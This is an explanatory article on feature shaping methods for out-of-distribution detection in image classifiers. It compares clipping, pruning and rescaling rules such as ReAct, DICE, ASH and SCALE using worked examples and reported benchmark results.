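# Feature shaping for out-of-distribution detection, and whether fixed rules generalise

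## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what is feature shaping?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. In image classification, the distinction usually depends on class. A network learns a fixed list of labels, and images of those classes from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID). An image whose true label is not on the list, such as a car shown to an animal classifier, is OOD. Blur or bad lighting does not make an image OOD in this sense. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog.

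Feature shaping methods aim to improve OOD detectors by changing the numbers in the last hidden layer of a trained network, for example by capping the large ones, before the detector computes its score. Several had the best results on the standard tests when they appeared. Most use rules that people designed by hand while working with particular networks and datasets. Zhao, Xu and colleagues argue in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that this limits how well the rules generalise.

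### Why classifiers are confident about classes they never learned

A standard classifier has no option for "none of these". It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. These probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier assigns all the probability to known classes even when an image is wholly unfamiliar. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no class for either, and the predictions scattered across many unrelated labels.

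A network forced to choose a class rarely spreads its probability evenly, although it could. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In a ten-class network, one logit of 5 and nine logits of 0 give the leading class a probability of 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

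*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks can be highly confident on inputs unlike any they were trained on. These networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. The rates almost always differ between classes, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the softmax probability of the top class approaches one.

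Pixel values have an upper bound, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, but experiments suggest that the bound offers little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 99.9% confident, which took a median scaling factor of 8.1. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and the network still gave 99.9% of them more than 95% confidence. The problem is milder with ordinary photographs. The same network averaged 80% confidence on house numbers from the SVHN dataset, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

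That last comparison also shows why detection is possible. The confidence on house numbers is far too high but still lower than on familiar images, and Hendrycks and Gimpel built their detector on this difference. In their digit experiment, a real digit received a higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time, even though confidence on the noise images averaged 91%.

One way to make the difference larger is to change how the network is trained. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a common method of training the network to give low-confidence predictions on stand-ins for OOD data (noise, corrupted or mixed images, unrelated datasets). A post-hoc detector leaves the trained network unchanged. It computes a score from quantities the network already produces and accepts inputs that score above a threshold as ID. The system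 can withhold its answer on the others or send them to a person.

### From features to a detection score

The usual image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a vector of features z, the numbers in the last hidden layer. The classifier head is a linear layer with a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, and the logit of class i is

ℓᵢ = wᵢ · z + bᵢ.

With C classes, the three scores that matter most for feature shaping are:

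- maximum softmax probability (MSP): maxᵢ exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)
- maximum logit: maxᵢ ℓᵢ
- energy score: log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

For all of them, a higher value suggests an ID input. MSP is Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. The energy score comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020). They define energy with a minus sign and use its negative as the score. This score is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log C, so the two often rank inputs alike.

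MSP discards the overall level of the logits, which the other scores keep. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A network that gives one class a logit of 15 and nine classes a logit of 10 therefore has the same MSP, 94%, as the network above with its 5 and nine zeros, although its maximum logit is three times as large. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both quantities tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the evidence. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number were hard to tell apart by their softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

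MSP is also less reliable when many classes are similar. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observed that a classifier with a thousand classes may divide its probability among several that look alike. Its confidence is then low even though the image is familiar, and the image is wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. They proposed using the maximum logit instead, which raised the average AUROC (a detection score, explained next) from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a dataset of scenes, but by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10.

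### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score OOD inputs higher than ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose 20 ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four OOD inputs have the scores 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 12.5. Pairing each ID input with each OOD input gives 80 pairs. The ID input scores higher in 20 of the pairs with the first OOD input, 19 with the second, 16 with the third and 8 with the fourth. That is 63 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is about 79%. A threshold of 1.9 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, as FPR95 requires. Two of the four OOD inputs also score above 1.9, so FPR95 is 50%.

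The two measures can change by very different amounts. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. FPR95 depends on a single threshold, which is set by the least typical ID inputs, whereas AUROC averages over the whole range of thresholds.

Papers also differ in which group they treat as the positive class. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use ID inputs, which gives the definition above, while Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs. This choice does not affect AUROC, but with OOD inputs as the positive class, FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, the detector would have to catch all four OOD inputs, and it would wrongly flag 12 of the 20 ID inputs, or 60%.

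### The OpenOOD benchmark

A detector's results depend heavily on which OOD images it is tested on, and early researchers chose their own. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, specifies the OOD images to test on for each of four ID datasets. It separates near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD data, which clearly differ from them.

| ID dataset | Classes | Networks | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
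|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | ResNet-50, ViT, Swin | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

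For the CIFAR datasets, the near-OOD sets show objects, as CIFAR does, and the far-OOD sets show digits, textures or scenes. Dividing sets by image content is hard with ImageNet's thousand classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means that a set was hard for the detectors of 2023. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand.

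Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the level at which to cap a feature. OpenOOD supplies a separate tuning set for choosing them. For ImageNet, this set has 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images held out from OpenImage-O, and its OOD categories don't overlap with those in the test data. An automatic search picks the setting with the best AUROC on the tuning set. This tuning therefore still uses some OOD data before the test, though none from the test categories.

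Feature shaping has to beat the plain scores. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, MSP reaches an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD data and 85.2% on far-OOD data. The energy score reaches 75.9% and 89.5%, so it does better only on the easier, far-OOD data. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues averaged results over eight different OOD datasets without separating near from far, and the energy score with a ResNet-50 reaches 81.0%. Their averages are not directly comparable with OpenOOD's.

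### The networks

Much of the early work on shaping used convolutional networks with ReLUs, especially ResNets. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A ResNet applies a ReLU at the end of its last block and then averages each feature over all positions in the image. Because a ReLU outputs only values of zero or more, the averaged features that reach the head are never negative. Such features are called rectified.

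Many newer networks lack this property. ConvNeXt is also convolutional, but Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built it by changing a ResNet step by step to make it more like a transformer. One step replaced the ReLU with the GELU, a similar but smooth function that gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs, and left accuracy unchanged at 80.6%. Another replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which centres each input's features around zero before applying a learned scale and offset.

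A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to let every patch draw information from every other. Swin transformers restrict attention to local windows. In a ViT, the features for the head are usually the output of the class token, an extra element that the network processes alongside the patches. MLP-Mixers use neither convolution nor attention. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) alternates small fully connected networks that mix information across patches with others that mix it across the channels of one patch. A Mixer uses GELUs and layer normalisation, and ends with an average over patches and a linear head.

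All of these networks have the linear head that a shaping method needs, but their features can be negative. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten of the best-performing ImageNet models, and only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have rectified features.

### Shaping the features

A shaping function f takes the feature vector z and returns a vector of the same length. The detector replaces z with f(z), passes the result through the unchanged head, and computes one of the usual scores from the new logits. Zhao and colleagues divide the existing functions into two types. An element-wise function computes each output from that feature's value alone, so a value of 1 always becomes the same number. ReAct, which caps every feature at a fixed value, is element-wise. A whole-vector function also uses the other features of the same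 input. ASH, for example, sets the smaller features of each input to zero, so a value of 1 may be kept in one input but set to zero in another whose other features are larger.

Shaping is appealing in practice because it needs no retraining, and some rules need no training data either. It also adds little computation. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so a second pass through the head takes about two million multiplications, compared with roughly four billion operations for the whole network. Shaping doesn't have to affect the classifier's answers, because the system can take the class label from the original features and use the shaped ones only for the detection score.

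One reason to expect that shaping can help is that it acts on information in the features that the logits lose. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, study a related problem, detecting wrong answers on known classes, and point out that a score computed from logits alone misses any variation in the features that doesn't affect the logits. For example, a head with equal weights gives the same output for many moderate features as for a single huge one with the same sum. A shaping function acts before the head adds the features up, so it can give the two cases different scores.

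A network with four features is enough to show the problem. Its head weights for the predicted class are all 0.5, its bias is zero, and its score is the maximum logit.

| Input | Features | Sum | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ID) | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar (OOD) | (6.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The unfamiliar input scores higher, so every threshold that accepts the familiar input also accepts the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input's first feature contributes 3.2 of its score of 3.5. Multiplying all the features of both inputs by the same number would not help, because the order of the scores would stay the same. A useful shaping function has to lower the unfamiliar input's score relative to the familiar one's, without information about which input is which.

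## Why does clipping large activations help?

In the four-feature example, most of the unfamiliar input's score comes from a single large feature, so limiting what any one feature can contribute would lower that score more than the familiar input's. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) introduced such a limit, and newer detectors still build on it. *Catalyst* (Hassan, 2026), for example, multiplies existing scores, including ReAct's, by a factor computed separately for each image.

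### The rule

ReAct replaces each feature z with min(z, c), where c is a fixed cap. Features below the cap keep their values, and larger ones become c. The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Run ID images through the network and collect the values of their features.
2. Set c to a chosen percentile of those values. At the 90th percentile, 90% of the ID values lie below c.
3. For each new image, replace every feature z with min(z, c) and compute the energy score from the clipped features.

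All features and all images share the same cap. In the example, where the score is the maximum logit, a cap of 2.5 does not touch the familiar input (2, 2, 1, 1) but turns the unfamiliar one into (2.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The order of the two scores reverses, as it should. Other caps work less well:

| Cap c | Familiar (ID) score | Unfamiliar (OOD) score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
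| 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Any cap above 5.4 is too high, because the unfamiliar input still scores higher than the familiar one. A cap of 1 ranks them correctly but also starts to cut the familiar input's features. A cap of 0.1 reduces all eight features to 0.1, which makes the two inputs indistinguishable.

ReAct also works only if the OOD input has a peak. An unfamiliar input with the features (2, 2, 1.5, 1.5) would also score 3.5, but a cap of 2.5 would leave that score unchanged.

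### Peaks in the features of unfamiliar images

Sun and colleagues designed the rule after looking at the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They plotted each feature's mean and standard deviation over ImageNet images and over plant photographs from iNaturalist. On ImageNet, the means were nearly the same across features, and so were the standard deviations. The means varied widely on iNaturalist, with sharp positive peaks for some features. On three other OOD datasets, the distribution of means was also skewed, with a long tail of high values.

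The plot of means is weaker evidence than it looks. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, so features that are high for one class can average out across the rest. A set of plant photographs is much narrower, so its means might be uneven without any photograph having unusual peaks. Detection results are a better test because they depend on each image's score.

Sun and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as one plausible cause of such peaks on unfamiliar images. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each value, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The network estimates the mean and standard deviation on its training data and keeps using them afterwards. Suppose a value averages 10 on ID images, with a standard deviation of 2, but averages 18 on some set of OOD images. Before applying the scale and offset, the layer turns the ID average of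 10 into 0 and the OOD average of 18 into 4.

To test this, Sun and colleagues re-estimated the means and standard deviations on a batch of OOD images and processed those images with the new values. The peaks disappeared, and the features looked much like ID features. AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. On Textures, a set of close-up patterns, it rose from 86.0% to 91.4%, compared with 89.8% for ReAct.

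The disappearance of the peaks supports the explanation more directly than the AUROC does. The experimenters could use different statistics for the OOD images only because they already knew which images were OOD, which is what a detector has to find out. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound rather than a usable method.

Batch normalisation also cannot be the whole cause. Sun and colleagues tried networks with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately, and with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the features. Neither stores means from the training data, yet OOD images still produced more erratic features. ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation. The only result that worsened was AUROC on Textures with group normalisation,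 which fell from 83.2% to 81.8%.

### Why clipping lowers OOD scores more than ID scores

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical account, which assumes the peaks exist. They model an ID feature as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative draws set to zero, as a ReLU does. They use the same μ and σ for every feature, which is consistent with the flat pattern on ImageNet.

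For OOD data, each feature has a mean drawn from a skewed distribution, and its value follows a normal distribution around that mean. Sun and colleagues approximate the resulting distribution with a lopsided normal curve that peaks at μ and has width (1 + ε)σ to the left of the peak and (1 − ε)σ to the right. A negative ε therefore gives the curve a long tail of high values. The spread σ can also be larger than for ID data.

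Clipping removes z − c from a feature above the cap and nothing from the others. Writing k for 1 − ε, the average amount removed is

k²σ φ(a) − k(c − μ)[1 − Φ(a)], with a = (c − μ) / (kσ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below a given value. Setting k = 1 gives the formula for ID features.

With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values Sun and colleagues use for their plot, clipping removes 0.04 from a feature on average when σ = 0.5 and there is no skew. A skew of ε = −0.4 raises this to 0.14, doubling σ without skew raises it to 0.20, and making both changes raises it to 0.48. A wider spread and a longer upper tail both put more of the distribution above the cap, so clipping reduces OOD features more than ID features.

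If clipping lowers the average OOD feature by δ more than the average ID feature, it lowers each class's average logit on OOD inputs by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights. OOD logits therefore fall further as long as each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues say they can assume this without loss of generality, because adding the same constant to every weight leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

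That justification works for MSP but not for the energy score. Adding a constant to every weight shifts every logit by the same amount, the constant times the sum of the features. This shift cancels in the softmax, but it changes the energy score by the full amount, which differs from image to image. For the energy score, the positive sum is therefore a real assumption about the head. Sun and colleagues point out that it is sufficient but not necessary, and their main experiments do not enforce it. When they enforced it by adding a constant, ReAct still improved detection.

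The argument is also about averages, whereas AUROC and FPR95 depend on how individual ID and OOD scores overlap. Zhao and colleagues note that multiplying all features by a large number widens the average gap between ID and OOD logits without separating them any better. The model is therefore a reason to expect ReAct to help when OOD features have a wide spread and a long upper tail, but it does not guarantee better detection.

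### The original results

In 2021, Sun and colleagues ran their main experiment on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with four OOD datasets: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places. For all but Textures, they picked categories that ImageNet lacks. To set the clipping threshold, they tried seven percentiles of the activations, using images of random noise in place of OOD data, and the 90th worked best.

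Averaged over the four datasets, ReAct lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4% and raised its AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. The best older detector in the comparison was ODIN, with an FPR95 of 56.5%. ODIN slightly perturbs the image and rescales the logits before computing MSP. ReAct helped most on iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4%, and least on Textures, where it fell from 53.7% to 47.3%.

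The improvement also depended on the score. With MSP, ReAct lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet by 9 points, compared with 27 for the energy score. MSP probably gained less because clipping mainly lowers the overall level of the logits, which does not affect MSP.

The position of the clipping also mattered. A ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, and ReAct clips the output of the last. When Sun and colleagues clipped after the first, second or third group instead, FPR95 was 84.8%, 76.3% and 63.9%, all worse than with no clipping. They attribute this to early layers responding to simple patterns that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

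On smaller datasets, the benefit was less consistent. With a ResNet-18 and six OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 71.9% to 59.6% on CIFAR-100 but only from 35.6% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10. On one of the CIFAR-10 tests, which used cropped images from the scene dataset LSUN, FPR95 rose from 10.2% to 17.0%. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), clipping at the 90th percentile raised the average error of all nine scores tested on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. The 2021 experiments included none of the test sets that OpenOOD later classed as near-OOD, so they give little evidence about OOD images that closely resemble the training data.

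### Choosing the cap

Sun and colleagues reported how the percentile affects detection and classification on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The detection figures are averages over the four OOD datasets.

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
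| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.1% | 92.1% | 72.9% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 1.2% |

Even clipping at the 99th percentile, which changes only one in a hundred ID feature values, lowers FPR95 by 14 points. Much of the energy score's error on these datasets therefore comes from a few very large values.

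Setting the cap too low does more harm than setting it too high. FPR95 stays within about four points of its best value when the cap is between the 85th and 95th percentiles, but at the 65th it is 16 points worse than with no clipping. The cap there is 0.5, which removes differences among ordinary features as well as the peaks. At the 10th percentile, nearly all features have the same value, and the network can hardly distinguish the classes it was trained on.

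Classifying from features clipped at the 90th percentile lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, but a system can avoid this loss by taking the class label from the original features. Choosing the percentile is harder, because the best value on this network may not be the best on another, and a detector in use has no labelled OOD images to test the choice on.

### BFAct: a smooth curve instead of a hard cut

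ReAct treats a feature just above the cap and one far above it alike, since both become c. BFAct, a later method by Kong and Li, replaces the hard cut with the curve of a Butterworth filter. Engineers use this filter to let low frequencies in a signal through almost unchanged while fading out high ones. BFAct applies the same curve to the size of a feature:

f(z) = z / √(1 + (z/t)²ᴺ)

Here t sets where the fading becomes substantial, and N sets how steep it is. Zhao and colleagues tested BFAct with N = 2 and t set to the 95th percentile of the ID features.

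With N = 1, the output levels off at t, like a softened version of ReAct's cap. With N = 2, it reaches a maximum of about 0.71t when z equals t and then falls towards zero, so a very large feature contributes less than a moderate one. In the running example with t = 2.5, the unfamiliar input's peak of 6.4 shrinks to 0.97, slightly below the output for a feature of 1. The unfamiliar input scores 0.78 and the familiar one 2.67. This gap of 1.89 is wider than the 1.45 that ReAct gives with a cap of 2.5, although BFAct also lowers the familiar input's score.

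On real images, BFAct's smooth curve had no clear advantage over ReAct. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-50 with eight OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 43.9% for BFAct, 42.3% for ReAct and 61.0% for the plain energy score. BFAct did better than ReAct on SUN, with 20.9% against 24.0%, but on Textures its 54.0% was worse than both ReAct's 45.8% and the plain energy score's 52.3%. The two methods used different percentiles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

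Both rules leave small features almost unchanged. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) and *LHAct* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2023) argue that a shaping function should also change unusually low values.

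## What do pruning and rescaling add?

ReAct lowers the largest features and leaves the rest unchanged. DICE and ASH do roughly the opposite by discarding small or unimportant contributions and keeping the large ones. One version of ASH then multiplies what remains by a factor computed from each input, and SCALE uses only this multiplication. Researchers disagree about whether the pruning or the multiplication improves detection.

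### DICE: removing weights from the head

Each feature contributes its value times its weight to a class's logit. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) examined these contributions in a network trained on CIFAR-10. On airplane images, only some features contributed much to the airplane logit. House numbers from SVHN also activated many of the other features, and the resulting contributions varied widely from image to image.

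DICE, short for directed sparsification, removes the connections that contribute least on familiar images:

1. For each feature and each class, average the contribution (weight times feature) over ID images.
2. Rank these averages across the whole head, keep the weights with the largest ones, and set all other weights to zero.
3. For each new image, compute the logits from the remaining weights and the original biases, and take the energy score.

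The head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 has about two million weights. Sun and Li used DICE to remove 70% of them, leaving about 614,000. DICE ranks weights by their average contribution, including its sign, so it removes those with strongly negative contributions first. It changes weights rather than features, so it is not strictly a shaping function, but it has the same effect as setting a different group of features to zero for each class.

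Sun and Li explain the benefit in terms of variance. If the contributions to a logit vary independently across OOD images, the variance of the logit is the sum of their variances, so removing some contributions lowers it by the amount they added. For example, removing two contributions with a variance of 4 each and keeping two with a variance of 1 each lowers the standard deviation of the logit from √10, about 3.2, to √2, about 1.4. OOD scores that vary less are less likely to fall in the range of ID scores. In practice, contributions can be correlated, which adds covariance terms to the sum. In Sun and Li's network, most covariances were zero, and the others made the reduction larger.

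Lower variance helps only if the average ID and OOD scores stay apart. Before any weights were removed, the maximum logit on CIFAR-100 was on average 6.67 higher for ID images than for OOD images. With 10% to 90% of the weights removed, the gap was between 7.28 and 8.04.

The variance formula applies to any set of contributions, including a random one, so it cannot be the whole explanation. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, removing 70% of the weights at random raised FPR95 from 58.4% to 76.3%. Removing the weights closest to zero instead lowered it to 52.8%, and DICE lowered it to 34.8%. Which weights are kept therefore matters at least as much as the reduction in variance.

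On the four test sets used for ReAct, DICE raised the energy score's average AUROC to 90.8%, less than ReAct's 93.0%. The two methods together reached 93.4%. DICE did better on Textures, with an FPR95 of 31.7% compared with ReAct's 47.3%, but worse on the other three sets.

DICE did not help with OOD images that closely resemble the training data. In Guglielmo and Masana's results for a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets, DICE raised AUROC over the plain energy score from 90.6% to 92.5% on iNaturalist and from 88.7% to 92.0% on Textures. On the near-OOD sets, it lowered AUROC from 72.1% to 70.1% (SSB-hard) and from 79.7% to 76.0% (NINCO). Its average over all five sets was 83.8%, slightly below the energy score's 84.0%.

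### ASH: pruning the features of each input

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) prunes features instead of weights. Its method, ASH, computes a percentile of each input's features and sets every feature below it to zero. At the 90th percentile, ASH keeps about 205 of the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 computes for an image.

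ASH has three versions, which differ in what they do with the surviving features. Let Q be the sum of all the input's features before pruning, Qp the sum of the survivors, n the number of survivors, and r = Q/Qp. A surviving feature z becomes

- ASH-P (prune): z
- ASH-B (binarise): Q/n
- ASH-S (scale): z · exp(r)

ASH-B gives all survivors the same value, chosen so that they add up to the original sum Q. ASH-S multiplies each survivor by exp(r), where r is Q divided by the sum of the survivors. When the features are rectified, the survivors cannot add up to more than Q, so r is at least 1 and every survivor grows by a factor of at least e, about 2.7.

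Unlike ReAct and DICE, ASH needs no statistics from the training data. It does need a value for p, and Djurisic and colleagues reported different best values for different versions and datasets. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over the same four test sets:

| Method | Removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | nothing | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| ReAct | nothing (clips at a cap) | 31.4% | 93.0% |
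| DICE | 70% of weights | 34.8% | 90.8% |
| DICE + ReAct | some weights (also clips at a cap) | 27.3% | 93.4% |
| ASH-P | 60% of features | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| ASH-B | 65% of features | 22.7% | 95.1% |
| ASH-S | 90% of features | 22.8% | 95.1% |

Pruning alone helps, but much less than pruning followed by one of the other two steps. ASH-B and ASH-S also improved on the energy score on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, with AUROCs of 92.1% and 91.0% against 84.9%. DICE combined with ReAct did slightly better on that network, at 92.7%.

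Djurisic and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that replaced each surviving feature with a random number between 0 and 10. With 65% of the features pruned, this gave an FPR95 of 45.4%, better than the plain energy score's 58.4%. Knowing which features are largest is therefore informative even without their values, though the values clearly help.

Setting the pruning threshold separately for each input matters too. Replacing the percentile of each input's own features with a single threshold computed from the training data raised the FPR95 of ASH-S at the 90th percentile from 22.8% to 54.7%. The exponential also helps considerably. Multiplying the remaining features by r instead of exp(r) gave an FPR95 of 36.7%.

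As with ReAct, the rule works best on the last features. When applied after the third of the ResNet's four groups of layers, ASH-S gave an AUROC of 41.4%, worse than guessing, and cut classification accuracy from 76.1% to 5.2%. Accuracy fell only to 75.0% when it was applied to the last features.

Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation for why ASH works. They conjectured that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning cleans up the representation. This conjecture does not explain why the multiplication in ASH-S improves so much on pruning alone.

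### SCALE: multiplying without pruning

ReAct shrinks the largest features and ASH-S enlarges them, but both lower the scores of inputs with a few peaks relative to those of inputs with evenly spread features. This helps explain why both work on the same network. ReAct cuts the peaks directly. ASH-S multiplies by exp(r), where the ratio r measures how evenly an input's total is spread over its features. If 2,048 features are nearly equal, the top 15% of them hold about 15% of the total, and r is about 6.7. If a few huge features hold almost everything, r is close to 1, so the score rises much less.

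Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that the multiplication is the useful part of ASH-S. Their method, SCALE, uses the percentile only to compute r and then multiplies every feature, large or small:

f(z) = exp(r) · z, with r = Q/Qp.

The multiplication changes the ranking of inputs only because r differs between them. Within one input, all features grow by the same factor, so the order of the logits and the predicted class stay the same, apart from the small effect of the biases. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy stayed at 76.2% with SCALE and fell to 75.5% with ASH-S.

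The ratio is harder to interpret when features can be negative, and *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets negative features to zero before computing SCALE's factor. SCALE uses the same percentile for every input, but a later method, AdaSCALE, varies the percentile by input.

In the four-feature example, the familiar input is (2, 2, 1, 1) and the unfamiliar one is (6.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Keeping the top two features gives r = 6/4 = 1.5 for the familiar input and r = 7/6.7 ≈ 1.04 for the unfamiliar one, so the multipliers exp(r) are about 4.48 and 2.84.

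| Rule | Familiar (ID) score | Unfamiliar (OOD) score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ASH-P | 2.0 | 3.35 |
| ASH-B | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ASH-S | 8.96 | 9.52 |
| SCALE | 13.4 | 9.95 |

Only SCALE corrects the ranking. Pruning removes a third of the familiar input's total but only 4% of the unfamiliar one's, which widens the gap in the wrong direction. ASH-S multiplies the familiar input by a larger factor, but not enough to make up for the pruning. ASH-B has no effect because it preserves the sum of the features, and with equal weights the score depends only on that sum. The example is artificial, with numbers chosen to make SCALE the only rule that succeeds.

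On real images, SCALE's advantage over ASH-S is smaller. On the four ImageNet test sets in the table of ASH results, SCALE reached an AUROC of 95.7% and an FPR95 of 20.1%, compared with 95.1% and 22.8% for ASH-S, although ASH-S was slightly better on Textures. On OpenOOD's ImageNet sets, SCALE's improvement was almost entirely on near-OOD data, where its AUROC was 81.4%, compared with 79.6% for ASH-S. Both methods had an AUROC of 96.5% on far-OOD data.

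SCALE is also sensitive to the percentile, even though it prunes nothing. Xu and colleagues report these AUROCs for ImageNet:

| Percentile | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| plain energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| 65 | 79.3% | 94.4% |
| 75 | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| 85 | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| 90 | 80.1% | 96.2% |
| 95 | 73.4% | 93.3% |

At the 95th percentile, near-OOD detection is worse than with no scaling. The denominator of r then depends on only about 102 of the 2,048 features, and Xu and colleagues suggest that so few features make the factor unreliable. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers a related explanation. It splits the features into a part that is decisive for the prediction and an insignificant part, and finds that SCALE benefits from higher percentiles when applied to the decisive part alone. With both parts, the denominator may need to include more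 features to capture the useful ones.

### The argument that pruning harms

Xu and colleagues support their method with a theorem. They model both ID and OOD features as the analysis of ReAct models ID features, with normal draws of mean μ and standard deviation σ cut off at zero. The theorem assumes that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID features than for OOD features:

μ(ID)/σ(ID) > μ(OOD)/σ(OOD).

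It concludes that, for some range of percentiles, the largest features hold a smaller share of the total in ID inputs than in OOD inputs:

Qp/Q (ID) < Qp/Q (OOD).

Pruning removes a fraction 1 − Qp/Q of the total, and this fraction is larger for ID inputs. The ratio r = Q/Qp is also larger for ID inputs, so multiplying by exp(r) increases their features more. If logits change in proportion to the features, pruning narrows the gap between ID and OOD scores, while multiplication widens it.

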